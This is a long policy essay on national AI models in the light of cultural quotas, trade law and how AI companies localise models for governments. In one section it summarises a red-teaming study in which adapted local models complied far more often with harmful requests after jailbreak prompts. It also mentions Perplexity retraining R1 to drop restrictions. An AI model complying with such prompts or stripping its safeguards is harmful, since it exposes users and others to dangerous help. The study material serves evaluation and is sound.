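The levy may return in another form. Culture minister Marc Miller wants the CRTC to set "strict minimums" for how much streamers invest directly in Canadian content, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026). That investment would replace part of the public money. By mid-November the government had not issued the necessary instructions, and Carney's office would not say whether it still wanted any contribution from streamers.

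The trade dispute was also unresolved. Carney met President Trump on 18 November and described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Four days later Greer said a deal was close (Global News, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*, 2026).

### What trade law would call a model

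A government that wanted to favour national AI models would first need to know which trade rules applied. A chatbot running on American servers looks like a service, while a model that a company downloads and runs itself looks more like a digital product. A culture ministry would probably prefer to classify both as cultural expressions.

| Classification | Consequence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
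| Computer service under GATS | Many governments, including the EU, have promised foreign companies equal treatment | They made the promises long before chatbots existed |
| Audiovisual service under GATS | Most governments made no promises and can favour their own companies | Most of what a chatbot does has little to do with film or music |
| Digital product under CUSMA and similar agreements | No discrimination by origin, though subsidies are exempt | The definition covers products made for commercial sale or distribution, which may leave out some free models |
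| Cultural expression under the UNESCO convention | States may protect their own, within their trade commitments | The definition refers to the creativity of people |

A government may not be able to escape its GATS promises by arguing that they are old. In the Chinese case, the Appellate Body also had to decide whether a promise on distributing sound recordings covered online music. China said it had meant only physical products such as discs, but the Appellate Body held that the words were general enough to include electronic distribution. By the same reasoning, a 1990s promise on "data processing" could cover a chatbot.

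The UNESCO convention defines cultural expressions as those that result from the creativity of "individuals, groups and societies" and have cultural content. A song that a musician writes with a model's help probably qualifies. The model itself is harder to classify, because it was trained on millions of human works but also does tasks with no cultural content, such as drafting invoices. Governments would have a stronger argument if they claimed the cultural label for particular uses, such as recommending films, rather than for everything a chatbot does.

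The North American exemption has the same difficulty because it lists particular industries, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't obviously a publisher or a broadcaster. Pierre notes that CUSMA doesn't address AI, and that the CDCE, the Canadian coalition of cultural organisations, doesn't want new provisions on digital trade or AI to create loopholes in the exemption.

Supporters of the UNESCO convention hope to settle part of this with an additional protocol on the digital environment, which an expert group convened by UNESCO has recommended. The parties already have non-binding guidelines from 2017 that apply the convention to digital media. A protocol would be binding, but only on the states that ratified it, and it would not override their trade commitments unless it changed the relationship set out in Article 20. It would probably be most useful in future negotiations, where a government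 could cite an agreed text when asking to leave AI out of a trade deal.

### Digital-trade clauses

CUSMA's digital chapter forbids a member country from treating a digital product worse because it comes from another member country or belongs to one of that country's companies. The chapter does not cover government procurement, and its ban on discrimination exempts subsidies. If the ban applied to AI models and the cultural exemption did not, Canada could still pay Cohere to build a model and buy it for government offices, but it probably could not forbid Canadian banks from using American models.

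A law requiring all chatbots, Canadian and American alike, to use a particular name for a disputed island would not discriminate on its face. The clause therefore restrains economic favouritism much more than control over chatbots' answers. Trade law was not designed to limit such control, though constitutional protection of free speech may do so.

Another clause stops governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation. It is unclear whether the clause covers a model's parameters, because they are numbers produced by training and not code that somebody wrote. Russia's draft values examination would not need the source code, because it would send questions through the model's programming interface. Checking whether a foreign model derives from another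 one could require more access, including to the training code. South Korea avoided that problem because it checked only domestic teams that had applied for state support.

These clauses are far from universal. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on source code and data flows in the WTO's e-commerce talks, partly to leave room for regulating its own technology companies. The text that most participants agreed on in 2024 contains neither kind of rule.

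### What the United States wants now

The second Trump administration has taken a much harder line. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president said he might impose tariffs in response to a list of foreign practices, including rules that make American streaming services fund local productions. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States, promising not to impose digital services taxes on American companies or make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. This rules out one way for Malaysia to pay for its national AI model.

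The United States has also complained about infrastructure for sovereign AI. Its 2026 report on foreign trade barriers lists a Canadian plan for a sovereign government cloud, according to *Digital Trade Alignment* (Geist, 2026). Geist expected the August deal to limit Canada's power to require that data stay in the country. Such a commitment could outlast the tariffs that produced it, because a president can lift a tariff alone, but both governments must agree to change the deal.

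Geist also describes the United States as the effective gatekeeper of the most capable AI, deciding who gets access and when. Exporters have withheld products before. When Britain put a 75% duty on American films in August 1947, the Hollywood studios stopped sending new ones, and Britain dropped the duty the following March. British cinemas could show old films and reissues for a while. A hospital or bank that had built its work around a foreign model might find it much harder to cope with a sudden loss of access, although open-weight models would reduce the disruption.

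### Which rules smaller states will give up

New Zealand, South Korea and Canada all gave up or cut back a rule that disadvantaged foreign suppliers and then spent public money. Spending avoids the trade dispute but is easier to cancel than a rule. Wilhelm reports a worry in the sector that a later government could cut an annual grant more easily than a contribution set by the regulator, and the Canadian budget's one-year allocation partly supports that worry.

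The same shift should occur in AI. This prediction covers rules announced since the start of 2025, by countries other than the United States, China and EU members, that make foreign AI companies or online platforms pay for national content or that favour national suppliers over them. In more than half of the cases where the United States publicly objects, the government will have dropped or weakened the rule by the end of 2028 and increased its own spending for the same purpose. The prediction excludes language and prominence rules because Canada's behaviour suggests that governments will defend them for longer.

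Canada's 15% requirement fits so far, though Miller's proposed minimums could partly undo that. In a later post, *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) counts about $1.5 billion in new or renewed public support for culture and news in the November budget, and concludes that the government has largely abandoned its attempt to make platforms pay. Malaysia's promise is similar but weaker evidence because it doesn't mention replacement spending.

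Australia is the main evidence against the prediction. In November 2025 its parliament required large streaming services to invest in Australian programmes, and in 2026 the government proposed a levy on Google and Meta to push them into paying news publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *Australia to tax Meta if it doesn't pay news publishers*). Australia sends well under a tenth of its goods exports to the United States, whereas Canada sent about three-quarters in 2024. Dependence on the American market may therefore predict whether a country gives way better than its size does. None of these rules was written for AI models, so the prediction also assumes that the US government will defend AI companies at least as hard as it has defended Netflix.

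## Whether protection changed what people watch, hear and use

Canada and South Korea weakened protective rules under American pressure, and how much they lost depends on whether those rules had changed what people chose. This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what people in the same country would have chosen without the rules. The best evidence comes from pop music, which has charts going back decades.

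### Half a century of music charts

Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010), in *Pop Internationalism*, collected music charts from 22 countries for 1960 to 2007, though some countries' charts started much later. The charts contained about 1.2 million entries by 23,377 artists. The researchers inferred most artists' nationality from where the artist made a first record or was born. Because charts list ranks and not sales, they assumed that a song's sales were inversely proportional to its rank, so the number-five song sold a fifth as much as the number-one song.

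Listeners in every country favoured their own artists, who had a larger market share at home than abroad. Worldwide, the share of music by domestic artists fell from the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, when it was below 50%. It then rose to almost 70% by 2007, while satellite channels and the internet were making foreign music much easier to get.

The 70% figure can mislead because large economies dominate it. The United States made up about 39% of the 22 countries' combined GDP, and American artists had about 90% of American sales, so Americans listening to American artists accounted for roughly half of the 70%. But domestic shares also rose in Sweden, Brazil and France.

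Four of the countries had radio quotas: France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Ferreira and Waldfogel compared each country's domestic share at different quota levels, after allowing for worldwide trends, local MTV channels and internet access. Going from no quota to a 40% quota was associated with a domestic share about 80% higher, which would turn a share of 30% into 54%. As a check, they tested whether music quotas were also linked to the popularity of domestic films and found no significant link, as expected if the quotas affect only music. A second check, on timing, supported an effect of quotas but cast doubt on the effects of MTV and the internet.

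This is the best evidence that a quota changed what people listened to, but it covers only four countries. New Zealand's quota was a voluntary target that came with public funding, so the estimate may include the effect of the money. The charts also depended partly on radio airplay, so a quota could push local songs up the charts even if nobody bought more of them.

Local music has since done well without quotas. Marginal Revolution's *Music markets remain deglobalized* (2026) quotes figures from The Economist. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of Danish-language songs in Denmark's top 20 rose from five to 18, and the Swedish-language share of streams of Sweden's top 20 rose from 29% to 55%. In Brazil, 96 of the top 100 artists on YouTube Music in one week of June 2026 were Brazilian. None of these countries was among the four with quotas, although Danish public radio has commitments to local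 music. One explanation, in Can't Get Much Higher's *Your Next Favorite Artist Will Be Your Neighbor*, is that streaming made it cheap to produce and distribute songs for a small audience, so record companies no longer need to concentrate on a few global stars.

Charts miss most listening, however. *A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) covers almost all paid streaming and downloads on the main platforms in France in 2017. French music led at the top of the market, but songs outside the charts made up 69% of consumption. Among those songs, American music did better on streaming services than in download shops. Relative to a French song, an American song at least ten years old had a 34% higher market share in streaming than in downloads. Records of about 15 million streams by 5,500 subscribers suggest that one cause was automatic recommendations,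 which favoured old American songs.

An earlier comparison by the British innovation foundation Nesta also found that domestic music had a smaller share online than in the charts, especially in France and Canada. Nesta's *The Fat Lady Sings for Airplay Quotas* predicted that broadcast quotas would almost certainly become futile. The Danish and Swedish charts suggest that quotas may only have become less necessary for local hits. The French streaming data suggest that local music still struggles below the top hits.

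### What French stations played

French radio shows more clearly how broadcasters respond to a quota. Two members of parliament, Provendier and Victory (2019), report in *Mission «flash» sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* that some stations played as little as 5% French-language music before the 1994 quota law. Later, some stations met 75% of their quota with only ten songs. Others played sixty French songs in a burst early in the morning, until the rules prohibited this.

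The 2016 limit on counting repeats raised the number of different French-language titles played on four large stations by between 23% and 46%. But the limit did not apply to foreign songs, so stations kept repeating foreign hits. According to Provendier and Victory, 46 of the 100 most-played titles were in French in the first half of 2019, up from 33 in 2015, while the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two.

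The culture ministry gave different figures in Larive's *Quotas Radio France* (2021), a deputy's written question published with the ministry's reply. It counted 27 French-language titles in the top 100 in 2015 and 41 in 2020, and presented the increase as a benefit of the 2016 law. Yet it also said that the 2020 figure was 41.4% higher than the 2019 one, which implies only 29 titles in 2019. Nearly all the growth therefore came in 2020, four years after the law. The two counts for 2019 (46 and 29 titles) presumably cover different stations, so neither reliably measures the law's effect.

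All these figures measure what stations played. Provendier and Victory recommended studying whether quotas cause French songs to succeed, because the link was still unclear. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, artists singing in French made 15 of the 20 best-selling albums of 2014. Twenty years of quotas could have caused this, or French listeners might have bought French albums anyway.

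A quota can also change the music itself. *Faddists, Enthusiasts and Canadian Divas* (Richardson and Wilkie, 2017) found, in a theoretical model, that a local-content quota makes domestic music more international in style. If stations want music that sounds like American pop but need it to be Canadian, record companies have a reason to sign Canadians who sound American.

### Korean films after the cut

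South Korea halved its screen quota in July 2006, but the apparent effect on viewing depends on which years one compares. Korean films took 63.8% of admissions in 2006, up from 57.8% the year before, according to HanCinema's *Korean films take 60% share*. Half of that year came before the cut, and one film, *The Host*, accounted for about 13 million of the 88 million tickets sold for Korean films. The share then fell to about 42% in 2008 and was back near 60% by 2013.

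Total admissions to Korean films fell by 11%, from 246 million in 2003–2005 to 219 million in 2007–2009. The average audience per film fell much further, from about 1.1 million to 640,000, mainly because the number of films rose from 222 to 342. The fall in the average therefore probably overstates the harm, because a loss of protection would not normally lead an industry to make more films.

The quota may have had little effect by the time the government cut it. Records from individual cinemas suggest that in the 1990s, cinemas that had not yet met their quota for the year showed more Korean films than those that had. By 2001–2004 that difference had disappeared, probably because cinemas wanted to show Korean films anyway. *The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance* (2008) also found that the quota did not help Korean films at the box office, whereas production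 budgets, reviews and the number of screens did. If the quota no longer constrained cinemas when it was cut, what happened afterward is weak evidence of what it did when it still constrained them.

### What Netflix offers and what people watch

Studies of streaming catalogues are less direct evidence of viewing, because they show what subscribers could watch rather than what they watched. Lumeau and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Aguiar and Waldfogel, which found that American titles dominated Netflix's catalogues in small countries, though their advantage was small compared with the one they had in cinemas. European works could make up 10% or 50% of viewing on a service that meets the European Union's 30% catalogue quota.

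Viewers outside the United States seem to be watching fewer American shows. The Economist, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, attributes this to streaming companies commissioning more local productions. European rules may have encouraged some of these commissions, but Netflix has also spent heavily in South Korea, which has no quota for streaming services. Without a comparison between similar countries with and without such rules, it is unclear how much the quota contributed.

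### The argument that industries take decades

Defenders of quotas say that short-term studies miss the main benefit. If record companies know that stations must play songs in French, they sign more French-speaking acts. Songwriters get more practice, and listeners grow up with songs in their own language, but these effects may not appear within five years of a new law. In *Martin Ajdari, President of Arcom, opens the round-table discussion on "chanson francophone"* (2025), the head of the French media regulator called radio quotas "indispensable" and noted that radio is the main source of new music for 58% of French people.

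French rap is probably the best example. The station Skyrock turned to it soon after the quota began and now has no trouble finding enough French-language songs. Provendier and Victory add that some stations encouraged artists to produce French-language music in genres where none had existed.

The argument is plausible but very hard to test, because a defender can credit the quota with any later success. Long-running protection has also failed. Parc (2018), in *Evaluating the effects of protectionism on the film industry*, examined South Korea's earlier quota on film imports, which the government enforced well. The import quota did not increase admissions to Korean films, and Parc argues that this was because it did nothing to make them more competitive. The industry began to thrive only in the 1990s, after the government had opened the market to Hollywood's distributors, though the screen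 quota was still in force.

There is good evidence that quotas change what broadcasters offer, fairly good evidence that they made domestic music more popular in a few countries, and weak evidence that they did the same for domestic film. Anyone who expects a national AI model to change people's habits therefore needs evidence that people will choose it.

### How well national models know their countries

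Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested whether sovereign models are worth choosing. They compared ten models, most of them from 2024, on questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway. GPT-4o and the small Llama3-8B were American. The other eight, which the researchers counted as sovereign, came from companies or institutes in France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden.

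The first test had 787 multiple-choice questions in the countries' own languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and existing question sets. One question was which of four holidays was not a major one in Korea's Joseon dynasty. Each model answered five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Country | Best domestic or regional model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
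|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B (Swedish) | 61% | 95% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its home questions. The Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is surely much larger. A fairer comparison for them is with Llama3-8B, the American model they were adapted from, but each scored about one percentage point lower than Llama on its home questions. Exaone, a Korean model of about the same size, beat Llama on Korean questions by 45% to 38%. A newer version with 32 billion parameters scored 75%, ahead of a Llama model more than twice its size.

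Averaged over all ten models, accuracy was 77.3% in the home language and 65.0% in the other languages. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108), and it is hard to interpret because the home scores include the two American models on the English test, where nearly every model scored well.

In the second test, the models gave advice on matters such as greetings, taboos and food, and continued a passage from a well-known national novel. Fifteen native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. For cultural fit in the advice, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean against 4.3 for HyperClovaX, and 5.0 in Norwegian against 1.8 for the Nordic model. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o on the Korean novel, 4.7 to 4.3. Exaone, a Korean model, wrongly advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress. With only two or three raters per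 country, small differences in these scores mean little.

The Thai results show both sides of the study's central finding, that sovereign models help speakers of less-supported languages but do not always serve their intended users well. Raters gave Llama's advice in Thai 1.0 for fluency, the lowest possible score, and gave Typhoon's 3.0. The Thai developers had trained the model to write much better Thai, but its knowledge of Thailand had not improved, and it scored slightly lower than Llama for cultural fit.

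The third test measured safety. The researchers put each of ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime and self-harm, into 75 prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Llama3-8B complied in 15.6% of the 750 attempts. The Thai and Nordic models adapted from it complied two to three times as often, and the highest rate among the models from smaller companies was 73.6%. The test used only one kind of attack, so other attacks might rank the models differently. Still, the comparison with Llama suggests that adapting it to local languages weakened its safeguards.

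These models are old, and their exact scores will not apply to current ones. The study also measured knowledge and manners more than values. But a government that promises its citizens a model that understands them better should have to show that it does, and most of these developers could not have shown that in 2024.

### Who uses national models

Comparable figures on use are scarce, and in those available the global companies lead. By Thorbecke's figures, Mongolia's Egune AI had daily users equal to about 0.6% of the country's population, while ChatGPT had weekly users equal to almost 9% of the world's. The difference between daily and weekly counts explains only a small part of this gap. In South Korea, ChatGPT was by far the most used chatbot in 2025, although several Korean companies offered their own.

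South Korea is now trying to change that by making AI services free through a programme called AI for All, which TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* described in September 2026. The science ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to give every citizen unlimited access to general-purpose AI services built mainly on domestic models. The government is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 processors in 2026 and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027. After a trial, the full launch should come by the end of 2026.

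That is about one processor for every 100,000 residents. It may be enough for short conversations, but probably not for unlimited use of AI agents that work for hours on a task, which use far more computing. Price may not be the main obstacle either, because ChatGPT already has a free version. Kakao, one of the companies chosen to promote Korean AI, has also been distributing that AI's main competitor since it added ChatGPT to its messaging app in October 2025.

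A useful measure of whether the programme works would be how many people still use the service after six months and whether they use it for work they previously gave to a foreign chatbot. The number of sign-ups will be a much weaker measure.

### Why an assistant is not like a song

Home bias may be weaker for AI than for music, and a distinction that Ferreira and Waldfogel discuss helps explain why. People disagree about which songs are good, so a market can support thousands of different ones. Where people agree on what quality is, the producer who can spend the most on it may keep a large share of even a very large market. Users mostly agree that a chatbot should get the tax form right and write code that runs. A Dane who plays a Danish song also gives up very little and can play an American one next, while someone who makes a weaker model their main assistant gets worse help whenever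 they use it.

Suppose a national model answers 95% of questions about local matters correctly and a global model 75%, while on all other questions the national model gets 80% right and the global one 90%. If 5 of a user's 100 questions are local, switching to the national model gives the user one more correct answer on those and nine or ten fewer on the rest. The national model would give more correct answers overall only if more than a third of the questions were local. People can use both models, but many will not bother to choose between them for each question.

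This result could reverse. By the same arithmetic, if the national model were only one percentage point worse on everything else, five local questions in a hundred would be enough to make switching worthwhile. Better open-weight models would help national developers close the gap. If all the leading assistants become good enough for ordinary tasks, people may start to choose by tone, humour or loyalty, as they do with songs. They would also switch if a foreign supplier cut off access. Naver, South Korea's domestic alternative to Google, shows that a general tool can win at home if it has good local content and services.

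Some languages may already be exceptions. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports on Votee AI, a Hong Kong company that trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, argues that AI is of little use in Hong Kong if it cannot handle the Cantonese used by schools, hospitals and the police. He also says governments are the most likely customers for sovereign models and do not need the most powerful ones. A government can get office workers to use a model that the public would not choose, because workers cannot easily switch when their employer supplies only one assistant.

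The number of national models will therefore probably grow faster than the number of people using them. At the end of 2028, in most countries that offer the public a state-backed national model and also allow the leading foreign assistants, the most popular foreign assistant will have at least twice as many monthly users as all public services built mainly on national models combined. But in schools and government offices where the state has made a national model the standard assistant, for official work staff and pupils will probably use mostly that model. The prediction fails if the most popular foreign assistant has less than twice as many users as the national services in at least half of these countries, or if staff and pupils in most of these schools and offices mainly use something else for official work.

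Mongolia fits the first part of the prediction so far. South Korea did too before AI for All, which is now the most serious challenge to the prediction. Russia offers no test of the first part because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, but it should offer a test of the second once its government starts reserving uses for sovereign and national models in 2027. A government that controls a channel may still not use it for a national model. Estonia, for example, arranged in 2025 to give ChatGPT to its secondary-school pupils.

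## How AI companies adapt their models to national demands

If most people keep using foreign assistants, a government that wants those assistants to reflect national values will have to ask foreign companies to change them. Film studios, streaming services and social networks have faced similar demands for decades, and have responded by producing locally, editing their products for individual markets, going to court or leaving the market.

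### How exporters of culture responded

DreamWorks Animation made *Kung Fu Panda 3* (2016) with a Chinese partner as an official co-production. The film therefore didn't count towards the 34 foreign films that China admitted each year on revenue-sharing terms, and its makers could keep a larger share of ticket sales than importers could. The animators also made a separate version in which the characters' mouths match the Mandarin dialogue. Studios adapt films this much when the market is big enough to pay for the work and local production brings a legal advantage, but they may do the minimum when they only need to satisfy a rule. After Britain set its film quota in 1927, American distributors paid for cheap British films, known as quota quickies, mainly to fill it.

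Removing content is a cheaper way for a company to meet a state's demands. Around the end of 2018, Netflix removed an episode of the comedy show *Patriot Act* in Saudi Arabia because the Saudi regulator said it broke a cybercrime law. The episode criticised the crown prince over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Netflix had a written legal demand, could limit the removal to one country and lost very little by agreeing. A company that sells the same version everywhere may change it for everyone. To protect its business in China, MGM digitally changed the Chinese invaders in its remake of *Red Dawn* (2012) into North Koreans for audiences worldwide.

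Companies tend to sue over money. Netflix asked an EU court to annul the European Commission's approval of Germany's plan to make foreign video services pay its film levy, but the court dismissed the case as inadmissible in 2018. Suing makes most sense where courts are independent and delay saves money, as it did for the streaming services that never paid Canada's 5% levy.

Meta has blocked news in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers. It said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds, so it could drop news and keep the rest of its Canadian business. Google, whose search engine would be much less useful without news, agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A company is more likely to withdraw a product that is worth less to it than the cost of complying, including the risk that other countries will copy the rule.

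AI companies have also withdrawn from markets. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. But adapting a model usually costs much less than making a second film. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through post-training alone, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). Companies will therefore probably adapt their models in most cases, and the main question is how much they will agree to change.

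### What OpenAI will change for a country

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how it adapts its models to national demands. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adopt its products, and aimed for ten national or regional projects in the first phase. Its motives were partly political. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI said it wanted a broad coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted at the time that nobody knew how far the company would customise ChatGPT, which mattered to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

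OpenAI set out its limits on localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026). Localisation may change a model's language, accent and tone, and a school version may follow the national curriculum. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, however, localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

The South Korean complaints show where this line might fall. Writing "East Sea" for Korean users is arguably a choice of language. Telling them that nobody disputes Dokdo would change the substance, because Japan also claims the islands. Moral questions are harder, since OpenAI also wants localised AI to reflect "cultural norms and values". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under its October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should normally describe the laws, norms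 and cultural views without taking a side. Dutch and Polish versions could each begin with their own country's law, but both should present the main arguments fairly. The model should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, whatever the country.

Local law is the main exception. If a law makes OpenAI leave something out, OpenAI's rules require ChatGPT to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything added. A user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But a government could also ban the notice, and OpenAI would then have to break its own rule, fight the law or withdraw.

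OpenAI also sets red lines that apply to every deployment, including those for governments. It says it won't let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy.

Unlike the red lines, the rules on facts and notices cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions and developers who build on its models to follow the same principles. The table applies the published rules to five possible demands, assuming that the government's own version counts as an organisational or developer product.

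| A government asks OpenAI to | ChatGPT for consumers | The government's own version |
|---|---|---|
| Use the local dialect | Allowed | Allowed |
| Teach from the national curriculum | Allowed, if facts stay balanced | Allowed |
| Leave out material that local law bans | Allowed, with a notice | Allowed, with a notice encouraged |
| Present its side of a dispute as settled | Not allowed | Possibly allowed, within the red lines |
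| Help find and persecute critics | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The fourth demand is the most contentious. The Model Spec lets developers override the default of objectivity, for example by telling the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could similarly try telling the model to answer as a supporter of its foreign policy. Whether this counted as forbidden manipulation would depend on how widely the ministry used the model, what it hid and how strictly OpenAI interpreted its rule.

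Consumers have a smaller gap in their protection. The Spec ranks rules by authority, and even hints in the context can override the lowest-ranking rules, called guidelines. Localisation may not override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. But the rule that no topic is off limits, which OpenAI illustrates with a question about Tiananmen Square, is only a guideline, so localisation may override it. The higher-ranking rule on objectivity would still discourage evasive answers, though it is less explicit about refusing to discuss a subject at all.

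### Whether the rules survived the rewrite

OpenAI revised the Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. The August changes, listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own limits. The October revision was much larger. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

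The main limits appear to have survived the update. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two texts and finds the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. In the 2025 edition, the localisation clause was in the section on red lines. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one unasked because they might like to hear it. By that rule, the model should not give the Emirati government's opinion just because a user is in Abu Dhabi.

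Two changes could still give governments more room. Under the new Spec, models should follow relevant social norms by default, which could support either ordinary politeness or deference to a majority's morals. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of "applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of the highest-ranking rules. All these rules describe intended behaviour, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Testing the localised models would therefore provide better evidence than the text.

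### The Emirati version and the Estonian pilot

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that it was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the country's government. The more controversial details came from unnamed people, who described a model tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line, though this doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to that.

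OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer. Civil servants could then compare it with the government's version, at least outside work. But OpenAI's promises to consumers about facts and notices apparently would not cover the government's version. OpenAI might be able to make that version follow a political line without breaking any of its published rules, unless the result crossed a red line.

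OpenAI also has reasons to please this customer. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was seeking another $50 billion from investors. The deal is in tension with the company's talk of democratic AI. Computer Weekly pointed out that Freedom House had ranked the UAE among the worst countries for political rights and civil liberties.

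Cooperation has since expanded. On 2 November 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and the two sides signed a series of agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four, on government services, energy, investment and education. The first pilot uses AI to help with regulatory checks on food imports, while officials make the final decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, mentions work for Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

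Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports a senior official as saying that the partnership began early in 2026. That matches the date of the G42 report, but it doesn't show that the specialised ChatGPT is part of the partnership or that anyone gave it a political line. A model that checks food imports would rarely need one. The education agreement could matter more, since pupils may ask about history, religion and government.

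Estonia's project is easier to defend. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes the national curriculum and local teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities, so it is presumably also an organisational subscription, which the company's promises to consumers need not cover. It may therefore have no stronger formal protection than the Emirati version.

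A curriculum also contains judgements. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government denies. Strong evidence supports the Estonian account, so a model can teach it without distorting the facts. Another government's curriculum might leave out a massacre or flatter a living ruler, and OpenAI would have to decide whether following it was still localisation. Estonia's free press and competitive elections make it more likely that a teacher or journalist would expose a distorted answer.

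### What other developers have published

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should treat political questions even-handedly by default. Companies that build on Claude can change many defaults, but Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't give the reason. This rule tells users less than OpenAI's notice but applies more widely, because it also covers other companies' products. However, the constitution covers only the mainline, generally available models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it, which might include a model made for one government.

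Google's guidelines for its Gemini app also call for several points of view on contested subjects, unless the user asks for a particular one. Google handles place names differently. Since February 2025, Google Maps has shown "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to those in Mexico, and both names to most others. This works for a map label, but the versions would be harder to keep separate in a chatbot, because users can ask why the name differs and what people in the other country call it.

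The French company Mistral presents local adaptation as a selling point. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. In February 2025 Mistral released Saba, a 24-billion-parameter model for the Middle East and South Asia. The company also lets customers train its models on their own data and run them on their own computers, which leaves many decisions about values to the customer.

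DeepSeek went further in January 2025 by releasing its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone alter and resell it. DeepSeek's own chatbot has to follow China's content rules, but a foreign government can download the model and retrain it without asking DeepSeek for anything.

### Open-weight models as another supplier

Open-weight models make a company's refusal less effective. If OpenAI declined to build a chatbot that praised the Emirati monarchy, the UAE could tune DeepSeek's model, or one of its own Falcon models, to do so. It could even use gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI can stop serving a customer who breaks its red lines on OpenAI's own system, but it can't switch off a copy the customer has downloaded.

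A refusal would still deprive the government of OpenAI's best models, its engineers and a brand that citizens already know. The difference might matter little for drafting routine letters but a lot for agents that handle complicated permits. If open models approach the quality of the best closed ones, companies will have less bargaining power. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on an earlier edition of the spec, rejects the idea that capable open models make such a document irrelevant. That seems right, because the document still governs what hundreds of millions of people get when they open ChatGPT.

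The same models also make it harder for a state to control how its citizens use AI. Albergotti argues that models small enough to run on smartphones will be harder to control than social media, particularly if dissidents share versions trained to question the government. Removing restrictions can be fairly easy. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided.

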